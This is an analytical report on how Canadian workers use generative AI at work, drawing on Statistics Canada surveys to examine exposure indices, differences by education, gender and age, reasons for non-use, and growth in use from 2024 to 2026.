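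One likely reason is that the groups combine very different jobs. The high-exposure, low-complementarity group includes 89% of sales representatives and salespeople in wholesale and retail trade, along with all computer professionals and all professionals in business and finance. Shop assistants probably score high because their work depends on speaking and understanding speech, which overlap with what language models do. But they work on a shop floor and may have little occasion to use ChatGPT. Professional services firms employ accountants and programmers from this group but few of its shop assistants, so the rate of AI use in these firms should exceed the group's average.

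Employers probably affect use as well. An office assistant in a consultancy may have a paid Copilot licence and colleagues who share tips, while one in a trucking company may have neither. An index based only on occupation cannot measure these differences.

Education is the main exception to the order the index predicts. It should have the highest rate of the six, because 69% of its employees are in the high-complementarity group, but it comes third. Teachers spend much of their day in front of a class, which raises their complementarity score but leaves them less time at a computer.

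### How well do exposure scores predict use?

The March 2026 figures support the index's prediction that AI would expose different workers than earlier automation did. Two decades of research had found that machines mostly threatened routine and manual work, and that well-educated people had less to fear. According to Mehdi and Morissette, 60% of employees at high risk from that earlier kind of automation are in jobs with low exposure to AI, compared with 18% of those at low risk. Exposure also rises with pay, from 48% of jobs in the lowest tenth of earners to 81% in the highest. Managers and professional services firms were well ahead of labourers and kitchen staff in using generative AI that month.

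Whether a job is done at a desk might have predicted AI use almost as well as the exposure index, though. Mehdi and Morissette find that 98% of employees whose jobs can be done from home are in high-exposure occupations, against 28% of other employees, so high exposure overlaps heavily with desk work. Most people use chatbots on a computer, so desk workers would probably use AI much more than other workers anyway. The index would have to predict differences in AI use among desk jobs to show that its 52 abilities add anything.

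Bick and colleagues provide a more demanding test by comparing exposure scores with actual use in detailed occupations in the United States. They examine several sets of scores, including the one by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Depending on the set, the scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Even the best set leaves nearly half of the variation across occupations unexplained, and the worst is little help in predicting use.

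They also cite Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026), who linked a 2024 survey of German workers to administrative records and likewise found that exposure scores predict use only moderately well. Their explanation is that AI use can be low even in a highly exposed occupation if people remain better at the work or if the technology costs too much.

In the American data, exposure scores are least accurate for clerical and administrative jobs and for jobs with a lot of autonomy. Clerical and administrative workers use generative AI less than their scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills, and that compliance rules or data privacy may limit their use. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. They don't need permission to try a new tool, and they may benefit more from finishing early.

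The same pattern could help explain the Canadian results. Mehdi and Morissette classify about four in five administrative and office support employees as having high exposure and low complementarity. If these workers face similar barriers in Canada, they lower that group's rate of 45.9%. Managers, who have more autonomy than most workers, are mainly in the group with the higher rate. This would mean that the gap between the two high-exposure groups depends more on who decides how the work gets done than on whether AI can assist with it.

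An occupation-level score can't explain why some people in an occupation use generative AI and others don't. That variation is large. In the American data, four in five detailed occupations have a usage rate above 20%, but few come close to 100%. Mehdi and Morissette acknowledge this weakness in their index, which gives the same score to programmers in one region who code all day and programmers in another who spend part of the day face to face with colleagues.

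### Old judgements, American jobs and a relative scale

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their index in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so the people who judged how closely each ability related to each application of AI could not have had today's tools in mind. The index also covers only "narrow" AI, meaning software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, and excludes systems that think and act autonomously. Mehdi and Morissette warn that the index may become less applicable as AI improves. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that generative AI gives reason to question the older assessments. Its measure uses 352 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, to trace exposure in European occupations from 2008 to 2024, so the scores can change as AI does.

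Felten, Raj and Seamans recalculated the older index in 2023 with more weight on language modelling, and Mehdi and Morissette report that the new version correlated highly with the original. Generative AI therefore seems to have changed the ranking of occupations little, at least by this method. But both versions work by matching abilities to AI applications, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the ranking.

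The index only ranks occupations by their exposure to AI. Because the cutoff for high exposure is the median, half of occupations count as highly exposed regardless of how much AI can do. Mehdi and Morissette's estimate that about 60% of Canadian employees could face AI-related changes to their jobs depends on this cutoff, and would have been much lower if they had drawn the line at the top quarter of occupations. The estimate exceeds half only because the occupations above the median employ more people than those below it.

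Using American job data is probably a smaller problem. Mehdi and Morissette assume that an occupation requires similar abilities in both countries, which is reasonable for a welder or an accountant but less so for jobs that depend on national institutions, such as some in health care and law. They also converted American occupation codes into Canadian ones, which sometimes meant averaging jobs that are not quite alike. Ten of the 500 Canadian occupations had no usable data, but these represent less than 1% of employment.

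### Where do software developers belong?

Computer programmers show how much a job's classification can depend on its complementarity score, *θ*. Mehdi and Morissette place all computer and information systems professionals in the low-complementarity group, whose tasks AI might replace in the future. Programmers need a lot of training, which raises their score, but they rarely speak in public, work outdoors or look after anyone's health, which lowers it.

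The Future Skills Centre's *Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain* (2025), a Canadian report that also classifies jobs by exposure and complementarity, reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives software developers as its example of high exposure and high complementarity, because AI can help with so many of their daily tasks. The two studies also disagree about nurses: the Future Skills Centre gives them as an example of low exposure, while Mehdi and Morissette put all professional nurses in the high-exposure group. Both studies classify data entry clerks as having high exposure and low complementarity.

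Complementarity would appear to predict use much better if Statistics Canada had classified developers as the Future Skills Centre did. Suppose that computer professionals make up 4% of employees and that three-quarters of them use generative AI. Moving them to the high-complementarity group would raise its rate of use from 53.8% to about 56% and lower the other group's from 45.9% to about 42%, widening the gap from 8 points to nearly 15.

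The Future Skills Centre's placement is a more convincing description of how developers work with AI now, since they are among AI's heaviest users and still have jobs. But Mehdi and Morissette are trying to identify work that AI could eventually do without people, and heavy use today might be an early stage of that. They add that computer professionals may also gain new tasks, because they maintain the systems AI depends on.

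### Does use mean that AI is assisting workers or replacing them?

The March survey cannot settle this disagreement because it measured whether people had used generative AI, not how that use changed their work. A translator who uses AI to check her own drafts and one who now only corrects AI drafts would both count as users and be in the same exposure group, even though AI assists the first and has taken over the central task of the second.

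Outright replacement is especially hard to see in data on use. A copywriter who lost her job to ChatGPT and hasn't found another is not in the figures. If a company installs a chatbot that answers customers' questions by itself, the remaining staff may truthfully say that they don't use generative AI. A low rate of use in a customer service job could therefore mean that AI has had little effect there or that it has already replaced some of the staff.

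The rates of use, 53.8% in the high-complementarity group and 45.9% in the low-complementarity group, don't measure how many workers AI has made better at their jobs or how many it may replace. Bick and colleagues point out that a new technology tends to make the tasks it performs less valuable and the tasks that complement it more valuable, and a single job can contain both kinds. An accountant who uses AI to sort receipts may spend the time saved advising clients, or may find that the firm now needs fewer accountants.

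Telling these outcomes apart requires several years of data on hiring, pay and the number of people in each occupation. Mehdi and Frenette, also at Statistics Canada, have begun to study employment this way, and so far they find that it has grown in every exposure group.

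## Do age, gender and education matter once people's jobs are taken into account?

Among people in similar jobs, those with degrees are still clearly more likely to use generative AI, and those over 55 are less likely to. Men are somewhat more likely to use it than women in similar jobs, although men and women had the same overall rate in 2024–25. Statistics Canada's two surveys seem at first to disagree about workers under 25.

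Overall rates can't show whether age, gender or education matters in itself, because the groups hold different jobs. Many 19-year-olds serve food and few are engineers, so a low rate among young workers may only mean that people who serve food have little use for generative AI. Equal overall rates can also hide differences between people in similar jobs. Suppose that 40% of men and 30% of women in desk jobs use generative AI, and 10% of both in manual jobs. If half of the men but three-quarters of the women have desk jobs, the overall rate is 25% for both men (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) and women (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10), despite the ten-point gap in desk jobs.

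In their June 2026 study, *Workplace artificial intelligence use*, Hahmann and Lovei used logistic regression to estimate how AI use varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. Their data came from the Working Conditions Survey, which covered workers aged 15 to 69 between September 2024 and July 2025. The model includes industry, occupation, the skill level an occupation usually requires, firm size, class of worker (private sector employee, public sector employee or self-employed), education, age, gender and region.

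### How to read an odds ratio

The odds of using generative AI are the share of people who use it divided by the share who don't. If 20% of a group use it, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one user for every four non-users. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in a reference group.

Hahmann and Lovei's odds ratio for men relative to women is 1.15, meaning men's odds of using generative AI are 15% higher than those of similar women. In a kind of job where 20% of women use it, women's odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the odds for similar men are 0.25 × 1.15 = 0.2875. That means 0.2875 / 1.2875 = 22.3% of those men use it, about two percentage points more than women.

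An odds ratio of 3.07 would raise the share of people using the tools from 20% to 43%, which is a little more than double, not triple.

The model itself has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *p* is the probability that a worker uses generative AI, and each *x* is 1 if the worker belongs to a particular category and 0 if not. The odds ratio for a category is *e* raised to the power of its *β*. Because the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, the ratios multiply. The model also gives each characteristic a single ratio for the whole workforce, so it assumes that being a man raises the odds by the same proportion in a law firm as on a building site.

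The table shows overall use and the adjusted odds ratios. If an interval includes 1, the difference from the reference group is not statistically significant.

| Group | Used generative AI, 2024–25 | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.4% | 1 (reference) | |
| Postsecondary below a bachelor's degree | 15.6% | 1.57 | 1.29–1.91 |
| Bachelor's degree | 37.0% (all with degrees) | 2.20 | 1.77–2.72 |
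| Graduate degree | 37.0% (all with degrees) | 3.07 | 2.46–3.85 |
| Women | 22% | 1 (reference) | |
| Men | 22% | 1.15 | 1.02–1.29 |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 10% | 1 (reference) | |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 27% | 1.22 | 0.95–1.57 |
| Aged 55 to 69 | 15% | 0.61 | 0.46–0.81 |

### Education

Education is more strongly associated with generative AI use than age or gender. Before adjustment, the odds of use for workers with a degree were about 7.3 times those for workers with a high school diploma or less. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 2.20 for a bachelor's degree and 3.07 for a graduate degree.

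By a rough calculation, well over half of the gap in use between people with degrees and people with no education beyond high school comes from the other characteristics in the model, chiefly the kind of work graduates do. The tools were used by 37% of people with degrees and 7.4% of those with no education beyond high school. Starting from 7.4%, the ratios of 2.20 and 3.07 give rates of 15% and 20%.

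The skill level of the job matters more than the worker's own schooling. Compared with workers in jobs that usually require high school or less, the odds of using generative AI are 2.29 times as high for those in jobs that require college or an apprenticeship and 4.31 times as high for those in management and professional occupations. The odds for someone with a graduate degree in a professional job are about 13 times (3.07 × 4.31) those for an otherwise similar high school graduate in a low-skill job. If 5% of such high school graduates used generative AI, about 41% of the professionals with graduate degrees would.

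The adjusted ratios leave out part of education's effect. A degree is often how people get professional jobs, and holding the job constant removes that benefit from the comparison. The ratio of 2.20 compares people who already do similar work, such as a paralegal with a degree and one without.

The pattern may not hold for every group of workers either. *Workplace AI adoption accelerates among Indigenous peoples* (Cole, 2026) describes a separate survey from spring 2025 by Toronto Metropolitan University and the Environics Institute. Among people with a high school education, 25% of Indigenous respondents used AI, compared with 5% of non-Indigenous respondents, while at university level non-Indigenous workers used it more. The survey had only 281 Indigenous respondents in total, so the 25% could easily be off by eight or nine points, but that would not close the gap. The researchers could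 not establish whether differences in the kinds of jobs people held explained the gap.

### Gender

Gender is the clearest case of a difference that appears only when jobs are taken into account. Men and women used generative AI at equal rates overall, but men used it more than women in similar jobs. Hahmann and Lovei suggest that the overall rates were equal because men are overrepresented in occupations and industries where few people use AI. For example, only 5% of workers in trades and transport had used generative AI. Use was also low, at 11.5%, in health occupations, where women are overrepresented, but this evidently did not offset the effect of men's jobs.

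*When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) gives another reason to expect this. Female-dominated occupations are more exposed to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, whereas exposure to AI more broadly is concentrated in male-dominated ones. If people used generative AI strictly in line with their occupation's exposure, women should have used it more than men.

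Men were also more likely than women to have used generative AI within the same industry. The rates were 21% for men and 13% for women in health care and social assistance, and 55% and 47% in professional, scientific and technical services. These gaps are much larger than the adjusted ratio of 1.15 implies. Given the women's rates, that ratio would put the men's at only about 15% and 50%. Much of the remaining difference probably reflects the different jobs men and women hold within an industry. A hospital, for example, employs surgeons and software specialists as well as care aides.

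The adjusted gap is also not very certain, and on its own a ratio of 1.15 would be weak evidence of a difference between men and women. Its interval starts at 1.02, so in a job where 20% of women use the tools, the rate for men could be from 20.3% to 24.4%. The model also makes 43 comparisons with reference groups, and if none of the differences were real, about two would appear significant at the 95% level by chance.

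The March 2026 survey makes it more believable that gender matters even when people's jobs are taken into account. According to Canadian HR Reporter, men were on average more likely than women to use generative AI in every category of AI exposure. The gap was 11.7 percentage points in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, but close to zero in low-exposure occupations.

The 11.7-point gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, far above 1.15. But the category ranges from shop assistants and office support staff to software developers, and most developers are men. Suppose that computer professionals make up 20% of men in the category and 5% of women, and that 75% of them use generative AI, compared with 42% of everyone else. Even if men and women in the same job were equally likely to use it, the rate would be 48.6% for men and 43.7% for women. That difference would account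 for about five of the 11.7 points.

A Danish study suggests that narrower job categories would not eliminate the gender gap. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 white-collar occupations, including accountants and customer support staff, between November 2023 and January 2024. Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT. The researchers linked the answers to government records on earnings and work history, and Humlum told Chicago Booth that the gap was still 16 points between women and comparable men in the same occupations. ChatGPT was then about a year old and its users were mostly early adopters, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to 2026. The study still shows that men and women with the same job title can differ a great deal in whether they use ChatGPT.

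*When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, offers several explanations for the gender gap in AI use. Women tend to rate their own competence with AI lower and see greater risks in it, and housework and caring for relatives leave them less time to learn it. When they do use AI, others judge them less competent for it. Hahmann and Lovei's model includes none of these factors, so it can't test them. If women expect to be judged for using AI, they may also be less willing to admit it in a survey, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

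### Age

Workers under 25 and workers over 54 both used generative AI less than those in between, but for different reasons.

Hahmann and Lovei attribute young workers' low rate of generative AI use mainly to their concentration in occupations that require little education or skill and where few people use the tools. Before adjustment, the odds of using the tools were about 3.3 times as high for workers aged 25 to 54 as for those aged 15 to 24. After adjustment, the ratio fell to 1.22 and was no longer statistically significant.

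The remaining gap may not be zero. In a job where 20% of young workers use generative AI, the confidence interval for similar workers aged 25 to 54 runs from 19% to 28%, so the survey could have missed a difference of several points.

Differences in jobs explain almost none of the gap in use between older workers and those aged 25 to 54. Older workers' odds of using the tools were 0.48 times those of the 25-to-54 group before adjustment and 0.50 times after it (0.61 divided by 1.22, using the adjusted ratios in the table). Workers aged 55 to 69 had a higher overall rate of use than workers under 25, 15% against 10%, but were less likely to use the tools than people under 25 in similar jobs.

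A survey from a single year can't separate the effect of being 60 from the effect of having been born in the 1960s. People close to retirement have less time to benefit from learning a new tool, which would be true of any generation. If the age gap exists instead because these workers learned their jobs without such software, it should shrink as they retire.

### Do the two surveys agree about young workers?

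The March 2026 figures show a large age gap, whereas the earlier regression showed no significant one. Canadian HR Reporter reports that in occupations with high exposure and high complementarity, 56.9% of workers aged 25 to 54 used generative AI, compared with 39.1% of those aged 15 to 24. The difference is 17.8 percentage points, and the odds ratio is about 2.1, well above the earlier interval's upper limit of 1.57.

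Sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Even if only 500 young people in these occupations answered the March survey, the margin of error on their 39.1% would be a little over four percentage points, or perhaps six after allowing for the survey's design.

A better explanation is that the March comparison controls for much less. It compares people within the same exposure group, but that group includes most managers, and few workers under 25 are managers. If managers, 75.1% of whom use generative AI, make up 30% of the group's workers aged 25 to 54 and none of its younger ones, the rate for the other workers aged 25 to 54 is about 49%, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 10. Many workers under 25 have also not finished a degree, and the March comparison, unlike Hahmann and Lovei's model, does not adjust for education.

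Proxy answers may have lowered the young workers' rate as well, since parents often answer for 20-year-olds living at home. This would help explain the difference between the surveys only if relatives answered less often in the earlier one. Young people who answer for themselves may also underreport their AI use. Canadian HR Reporter cites a private survey in which 56% of Generation Z employees felt guilty about using AI to produce work, compared with 43% of employees overall.

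The gap may also have actually widened. The earliest Working Conditions Survey interviews took place a year and a half before March 2026, and use grew quickly in between. If employers gave the new tools mostly to established staff, use would have grown more among workers over 25.

The two results are therefore compatible. Most of the young workers' low rate comes from the jobs they hold and the education they have so far, but a gap of a few points between people in the same job would fit both surveys. A regression on the March data with the same adjustments as the earlier one could test this.

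### Region, firm size and self-employment

Overall use of generative AI in 2024–25 was highest in British Columbia (25%) and Ontario (24%), followed by Quebec and Alberta (both 21%), Atlantic Canada (18%), and Manitoba and Saskatchewan (17%). Once Hahmann and Lovei adjusted for jobs and personal characteristics, only British Columbia differed significantly from Ontario, with an odds ratio of 1.25. This means that if 20% of a group of workers in Ontario used generative AI, about 24% of similar workers in British Columbia would. Hahmann and Lovei don't explain the difference.

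Differences by firm size also shrank after adjustment. In private firms with fewer than 20 employees, 15% of employees had used generative AI, compared with 17% in firms with 20 to 99 employees, 24% in those with 100 to 500 and 23% in larger ones. After adjustment, only firms with 100 to 500 employees differed significantly from the smallest firms, with a ratio of 1.28 and a confidence interval starting at 1.01. If large firms' bigger budgets and technical departments were the cause, firms with over 500 employees should have shown at least as strong an effect, but their ratio was only 1.11, which was not significant. The result for mid-sized firms could well be due to chance.

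Self-employed workers (26%) and public sector employees (25%) had the highest overall rates of use, but after adjustment neither group differed significantly from employees of the smallest firms. The adjusted ratio for public sector employees was 0.87. Their kind of work seems to explain their high overall rate, since governments employ many teachers and other professionals. The adjusted ratio for the self-employed was 1.13, which is not firm evidence that having no employer to forbid the tools makes a difference.

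### Similar jobs are not identical jobs

Hahmann and Lovei's model sorts workers into ten broad occupational groups, so a physician who writes referral letters and an aide who helps patients wash are both in health occupations. The model also uses industry and skill level, which separates these two, but it would still treat a radiologist and a psychiatrist in the same hospital as having the same kind of job.

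This matters most for education and gender. If graduates within a group tend to do more of the writing and analysis, a difference that comes from their tasks will appear in the model as an effect of their degrees. The same problem arises for gender if women in an office more often answer the telephone while men prepare the reports. Hahmann and Lovei raise this problem, and as a check they re-estimated the model with broader and narrower categories of occupation and industry. It is reassuring that their main findings held, but even the narrowest categories don't capture how two people with the same job title divide up their day.

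The model also leaves out working hours, time in the job and whether the employer provides or forbids AI tools. A student who works eight hours a week has far fewer occasions to try ChatGPT than a full-time colleague. Students and new hires are likely to be young, so these factors could explain part of any remaining age gap.

None of the ratios establishes a cause. People who like learning new things may be more likely both to finish a graduate degree and to try a chatbot. If so, sending more people to graduate school would raise AI use by much less than the ratio implies. AI use could also affect which jobs people hold, if employees who use the tools well are promoted to professional posts. Testing whether lack of training holds older workers back, for instance, would require an experiment in which an employer offered training to some of them at random and compared their later AI use with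 that of the rest.

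## Why do almost two-thirds of workers not use it?

Most workers who had not used generative AI in the year to March 2026 said it didn't apply to their job or didn't interest them. These non-users made up 64.1% of all workers. Canadian HR Reporter gives the share of non-users who cited each of three reasons, and multiplying each share by 0.641 gives the share of all workers.

| Reason for not using generative AI | Share of non-users | Share of all workers |
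|---|---|---|
| No applicability to the job | 56.0% | 35.9% |
| No interest | 21.6% | 13.8% |
| Security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns | 9.8% | 6.3% |

By coincidence, the workers who called the tools inapplicable were as numerous as those who used them, at about 7.6 million each.

Liang also lists a lack of skills or knowledge, and organizational policies, but gives no percentages for them. If the list runs from most to least common reason, as its first three items do, fewer than 9.8% of non-users cited each of these.

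### One reason or several?

The percentages could count only each worker's main reason, or every reason a worker gave. In its questionnaire, Statistics Canada asks for "the reasons", in the plural, and lists eleven answers, but does not instruct workers to choose more than one.

The three published shares add up to 87.4%. If each person gave a single reason, the other eight answers account for 12.6% of non-users, or about 8% of all workers. Those eight are lack of access, difficulty fitting the tools into existing work, lack of skills or knowledge, lack of structured training, no time at work to learn informally, employer policy, few incentives, and "other". If people could choose several reasons, these answers could be much more common, because someone with no interest in ChatGPT may also not know how to use it.

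Non-users who chose "No applicability" may have been unable to give any other reason. That answer comes last, after "other", where questionnaires often put an answer that rules out the rest. "None of the above" has the same position in the question about which technologies people used. If so, the remaining reasons came from the 44.0% of non-users who did not call the tools inapplicable, and about half of that group had no interest, while 22% had security, privacy or ethical concerns.

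The questionnaire also splits lack of know-how into separate answers for skills, training and time to learn. If each drew 4% of non-users, none would be large enough to make the news, but their total would exceed the share of non-users with security or ethical concerns.

### What non-users knew about the tools

The 93.4% of workers who were aware of generative AI include people who said they did not have a good understanding of its use. The wording could also have affected the answers, since Statistics Canada described the tools in general terms, while a question in the Environics Institute's *Employment and Skills in Canada* (2025) named products such as ChatGPT and Midjourney.

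MobileSyrup reports that only 15% of workers who were aware of generative AI tools were very familiar with how the tools could apply to their current work. The familiarity answers described earlier and the share of users together give a rough breakdown of the non-users, assuming that everyone who used generative AI at work knew how it could apply there.

| Answer | Share of all workers | Share of non-users |
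|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the tools, but they do not apply | 34.9% | 54.5% |
| Knew how they could apply, but did not use them | 12.2% | 19.0% |
| Aware of them, but not how they could apply | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Had never heard of them | 6.6% | 10.3% |

The assumption will not hold for everyone. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and found no use for it is a user, but may have answered that it does not apply. The second row should include one more non-user for each person who did this.

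By this estimate, more than a quarter of non-users had never heard of generative AI or did not know how it could apply to their work. Yet lack of skills or knowledge appears to rank below security and ethical concerns as a reason for not using it. Some of these non-users must therefore have given another reason, such as lack of interest, or not been asked for one.

Statistics Canada chooses which questions to ask partly based on earlier answers, so it may have skipped people who had never heard of the tools. If the 56.0% excludes them, it corresponds to about 32% of all workers, slightly less than the share who use the tools.

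### Does "not applicable" explain non-use?

The kinds of jobs non-users hold suggest that many of them have little use for the tools at work. In occupations with low AI exposure, such as the skilled trades and food service, 85.8% of workers had not used them. Based on 2021 employment shares, these non-users make up about 34% of the workforce and just over half of all non-users. The Angus Reid Institute's *Artificial intelligence, real concerns*, a report on a Canadian poll, likewise suggests that low use at work may have much to do with a lack of applications in manual, blue-collar jobs, but the pollster did not test this interpretation.

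A similar divide exists elsewhere. In a survey of nearly 6,000 entry-level workers in 17 countries by the employment organization Generation, 80% to 90% of those in the technology industry used AI, compared with 10% to 15% in skilled trades, according to Techtalent.ca. This suggests that the main obstacle is not something particular to Canada, such as its privacy laws or its employers' caution.

Private sector employees were also more likely than public sector employees to say that the tools did not apply to their work. Most restaurants, trucking companies and building contractors are private, while governments employ many teachers and administrators, so we would expect this difference if people described their work accurately. The difference could also arise if each person gave only one reason and more public employees named a workplace rule, leaving fewer to say that the tools did not apply.

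Respondents who answered "no applicability" probably had their main duties in mind. Anyone who used the tools once in twelve months counts as a user, so the answer, taken literally, means that the tools could not have helped with a single email, form or question all year, which is true of few jobs. A bricklayer who says that ChatGPT has nothing to do with bricklaying is correct, even if it could have helped him dispute an invoice.

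Manual work cannot explain all of these answers either. About 30% of the workforce are non-users in high-exposure occupations. If three-quarters of the non-users in low-exposure jobs called the tools inapplicable, about a third of those in high-exposure jobs must have done the same to reach the national total. Some of the non-users in high-exposure jobs are shop assistants, who may be right, but others are office staff and accountants, who work largely with text and figures.

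About one in seven tradespeople and transport and equipment operators use generative AI, but some of the others may have no use for it. For example, a site supervisor writes schedules and safety reports that labourers on the same site don't have to write. Some of those counted as users may also have tried a chatbot and found it useless.

Workers need some idea of what a tool can do to decide whether it applies to their job. In the familiarity question, workers could say that generative AI did not apply only by choosing "familiar with Generative AI tools, but they have no applicability". They therefore had to say they were familiar with the tools, whether they had spent hours using them or only read about them.

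Statistics Canada also asked how often people used generative AI outside work. Comparing those answers with workers' reasons for not using it at work would help show how well informed those reasons are. For example, a crane operator who uses ChatGPT at home every week can better judge whether it would be useful in the cab than one who has never used it.

Relatives who answered for workers probably raised the share of "not applicable" answers. A roofer's wife, for example, can easily say that the tools don't apply to roofing. She is less likely to know whether his employer has an AI policy, and she may not want to say that he lacks the skills.

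Small businesses that have not adopted AI give a similar answer. Their most common explanation is a "lack of perceived need", according to the Future Skills Centre, which concludes that they need to be taught about the benefits. That conclusion holds only if the firms are mistaken, but some may have looked into AI and found nothing worth paying for.

It is therefore plausible that generative AI is "not applicable" to the main duties of most manual and face-to-face jobs. That is much less convincing for desk jobs, where the answer may often mean that the person has not found a use yet.

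### Training and access

Lack of training probably holds back more people than the Canadian figures indicate. In the Generation survey, non-users cited a lack of training and uncertainty about how AI applied to their role. Statistics Canada's list of reasons did not include that uncertainty, so Canadian workers who felt it would have had to choose a similar reason, such as lack of skills or no applicability. However, entry-level workers are still learning their jobs and may feel the lack of guidance more than experienced staff do.

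Some workers can use the tools without employer training. Money.ca's *Canadian workers are open to artificial intelligence* reports on a TD Bank survey in which only a fraction of workers used AI consistently and even fewer had received training from their employer, so at least some regular users must have managed without it. They were probably the keenest, and their success is weak evidence that a reluctant colleague could do the same.

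Access should be a minor obstacle for most office workers. The Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on the job* (2026) describes generative AI as "extremely accessible" because workers can use it whatever their company's plans. But a free chatbot is not much help to someone whose work computer blocks the website, or who has no computer at work. It also can't search a company's files unless the employer connects it to them.

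### Employers' rules

Most workplaces seem to lack settled rules on AI. In a survey reported by Western Standard, 31% of employees who use AI said their employer had a formal policy on it, and another 30% said rules were still being developed. Many formal policies set out which uses are acceptable rather than banning AI.

The survey also misses workers who obey an employer's ban on AI, because it put this question only to people who use AI. If 10% of employers banned generative AI, and the ban stopped nine in ten of the employees who would otherwise use it, only about 1% of users would work under a ban, even though bans would affect about 10% of potential users. Statistics Canada asked non-users for their reasons, so its data are better suited to finding the effect of bans, but Liang gives no figure for employer policy.

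Having no rules can also discourage use. Techtalent.ca describes a survey by the staffing firm Express Employment International in which only 29% of companies provided a list of approved or preferred AI tools. A cautious employee at one of the other companies may decide it is safest to use none. The survey covers companies, so it can't establish how many workers hold back for this reason.

Some employers instead require their staff to use generative AI, and Canadian HR Reporter refers to a "surging number" of them. Such requirements could lead people with no interest in the tools to start using them, though some may do only the minimum.

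### Refusal on principle

At most 9.8% of non-users, or about 1.3 million people, cited security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns, and only some of them were refusing on principle. A nurse who won't paste patients' records into a chatbot might gladly use a secure version. An illustrator who objects to companies training AI on other artists' work without permission would refuse that version too. Statistics Canada groups both kinds of concern in one answer. Some people with moral objections may also have answered that they had no interest, which is easier to say to an interviewer.

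Private surveys suggest much wider hostility to generative AI, but they don't measure how many workers avoid it for that reason. Canadian HR Reporter cites a survey by the Adaptavist Group, a technology company, in which 36% of workers said they would remove generative AI tools from the world entirely if they could. In another survey, 39% said that using AI for parts of their job feels like cheating. Workers who would remove the tools may still use them, and those who feel that they are cheating when they use AI presumably do use it. Statistics Canada's 9.8% is the better guide to how often such concerns keep people from using the tools, because the agency asked non-users directly for their reasons.

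In an April 2026 survey by Toronto Metropolitan University researchers, Canadians seemed to favour disclosure of AI use over outright restriction, and around 60% supported disclosure in workplace tasks. A disclosure rule might reassure some people who worry about cheating, but it could put off others who don't want their manager to know they use AI.

### Which reasons could change?

Better tools could make generative AI applicable to more jobs, mainly by helping with the paperwork and questions that come with manual work. An electrician with both hands in a fuse box can't type, but could talk to an assistant that answers aloud. Generating text or images can't replace the physical work itself, such as carrying plates to a table. If a restaurant bought a robot to do that, the waiter would not become a user of generative AI and might lose the job.

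Security and privacy concerns could ease if employers provided versions that keep data inside the company. Environmental objections might weaken if the tools used less energy. More capable models would not resolve objections to how companies obtained their training data, and could even strengthen them by competing more directly with the people whose work was used in training.

Employers could remove some barriers even if the technology doesn't improve, by lifting a ban, buying licences or setting aside an hour a week for practice. It is harder to predict whether uninterested workers will change their minds. Some will become curious when colleagues start finishing early, while others like their work as it is or expect to retire soon.

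Workers count as past-year users if they used the tools even once, so a small change in what people consider applicable would have a large effect on the share of users. If one in four of the workers who called the tools inapplicable used them once in a year, the national share would rise by nine percentage points, to about 45%. Roach thinks non-users' views could change, "potentially quite quickly".

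Statistics Canada asked for reasons again in September 2026, with the same eleven answers. The share of non-users who call the tools inapplicable could rise between the two surveys even if no one changes their mind about that. If half of the non-users with no interest started using generative AI and everyone else stayed the same, non-users would fall from 64.1% to about 57% of workers. The share of them citing inapplicability would rise from 56% to about 63%, although the same number of people would be giving that reason.

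## How fast is use growing?

The share of Canadian workers who had used generative AI at work in the previous year more than doubled in about eighteen months, from 16.6% in autumn 2024 to 35.9% in March 2026. It was 29.5% in summer 2025 and almost certainly kept rising after that. It is harder to tell whether growth slowed, because the figures up to July 2025 come from one Statistics Canada survey and the March 2026 figure from another.

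Statistics Canada began asking workers about generative AI in September 2024, in an earlier survey. It published those answers on 17 June 2026, six weeks before the March figures. The March survey was a first only for the monthly supplement to the Labour Force Survey, despite the headline of Friesen's (2026) report on the results, *StatCan's first AI workforce survey finds AI still has to prove its place*. Generative AI appears once in Statistics Canada's *List of topics in the Monthly Supplement to the Labour Force Survey* (2026), which covers January 2022 to July 2026.

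### The four waves of the Working Conditions Survey

The earlier figures come from a survey on job quality, including schedules, physical risks and support from colleagues. Only one of its 65 questions was about AI. The survey had four waves, each lasting about a month, and Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Working Conditions, 2024-2025* (2026) gives their dates. The table adds the March 2026 figure for comparison, with the rough interval estimated earlier.

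| When people answered | Past-year use | 95% confidence interval | Points gained per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September to 18 October 2024 | 16.6% | 15.3–18.0 | |
| 16 December 2024 to 17 January 2025 | 20.1% | 18.5–21.6 | 1.2 |
| 17 March to 17 April 2025 | 22.6% | 21.1–24.1 | 0.8 |
| 23 June to 18 July 2025 | 29.5% | 27.5–31.2 | 2.2 |
| Late March 2026 (Labour Force Survey) | 35.9% | about 35–37 | 0.7 |

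Past-year use rose by 12.9 percentage points over the nine months spanned by the four waves, or about 1.4 points a month. Slightly more than half of that increase, 6.9 points, came between March and July 2025, although *Workplace artificial intelligence use* gives the share as "nearly half". Hahmann and Lovei suggest that uptake may have been accelerating.

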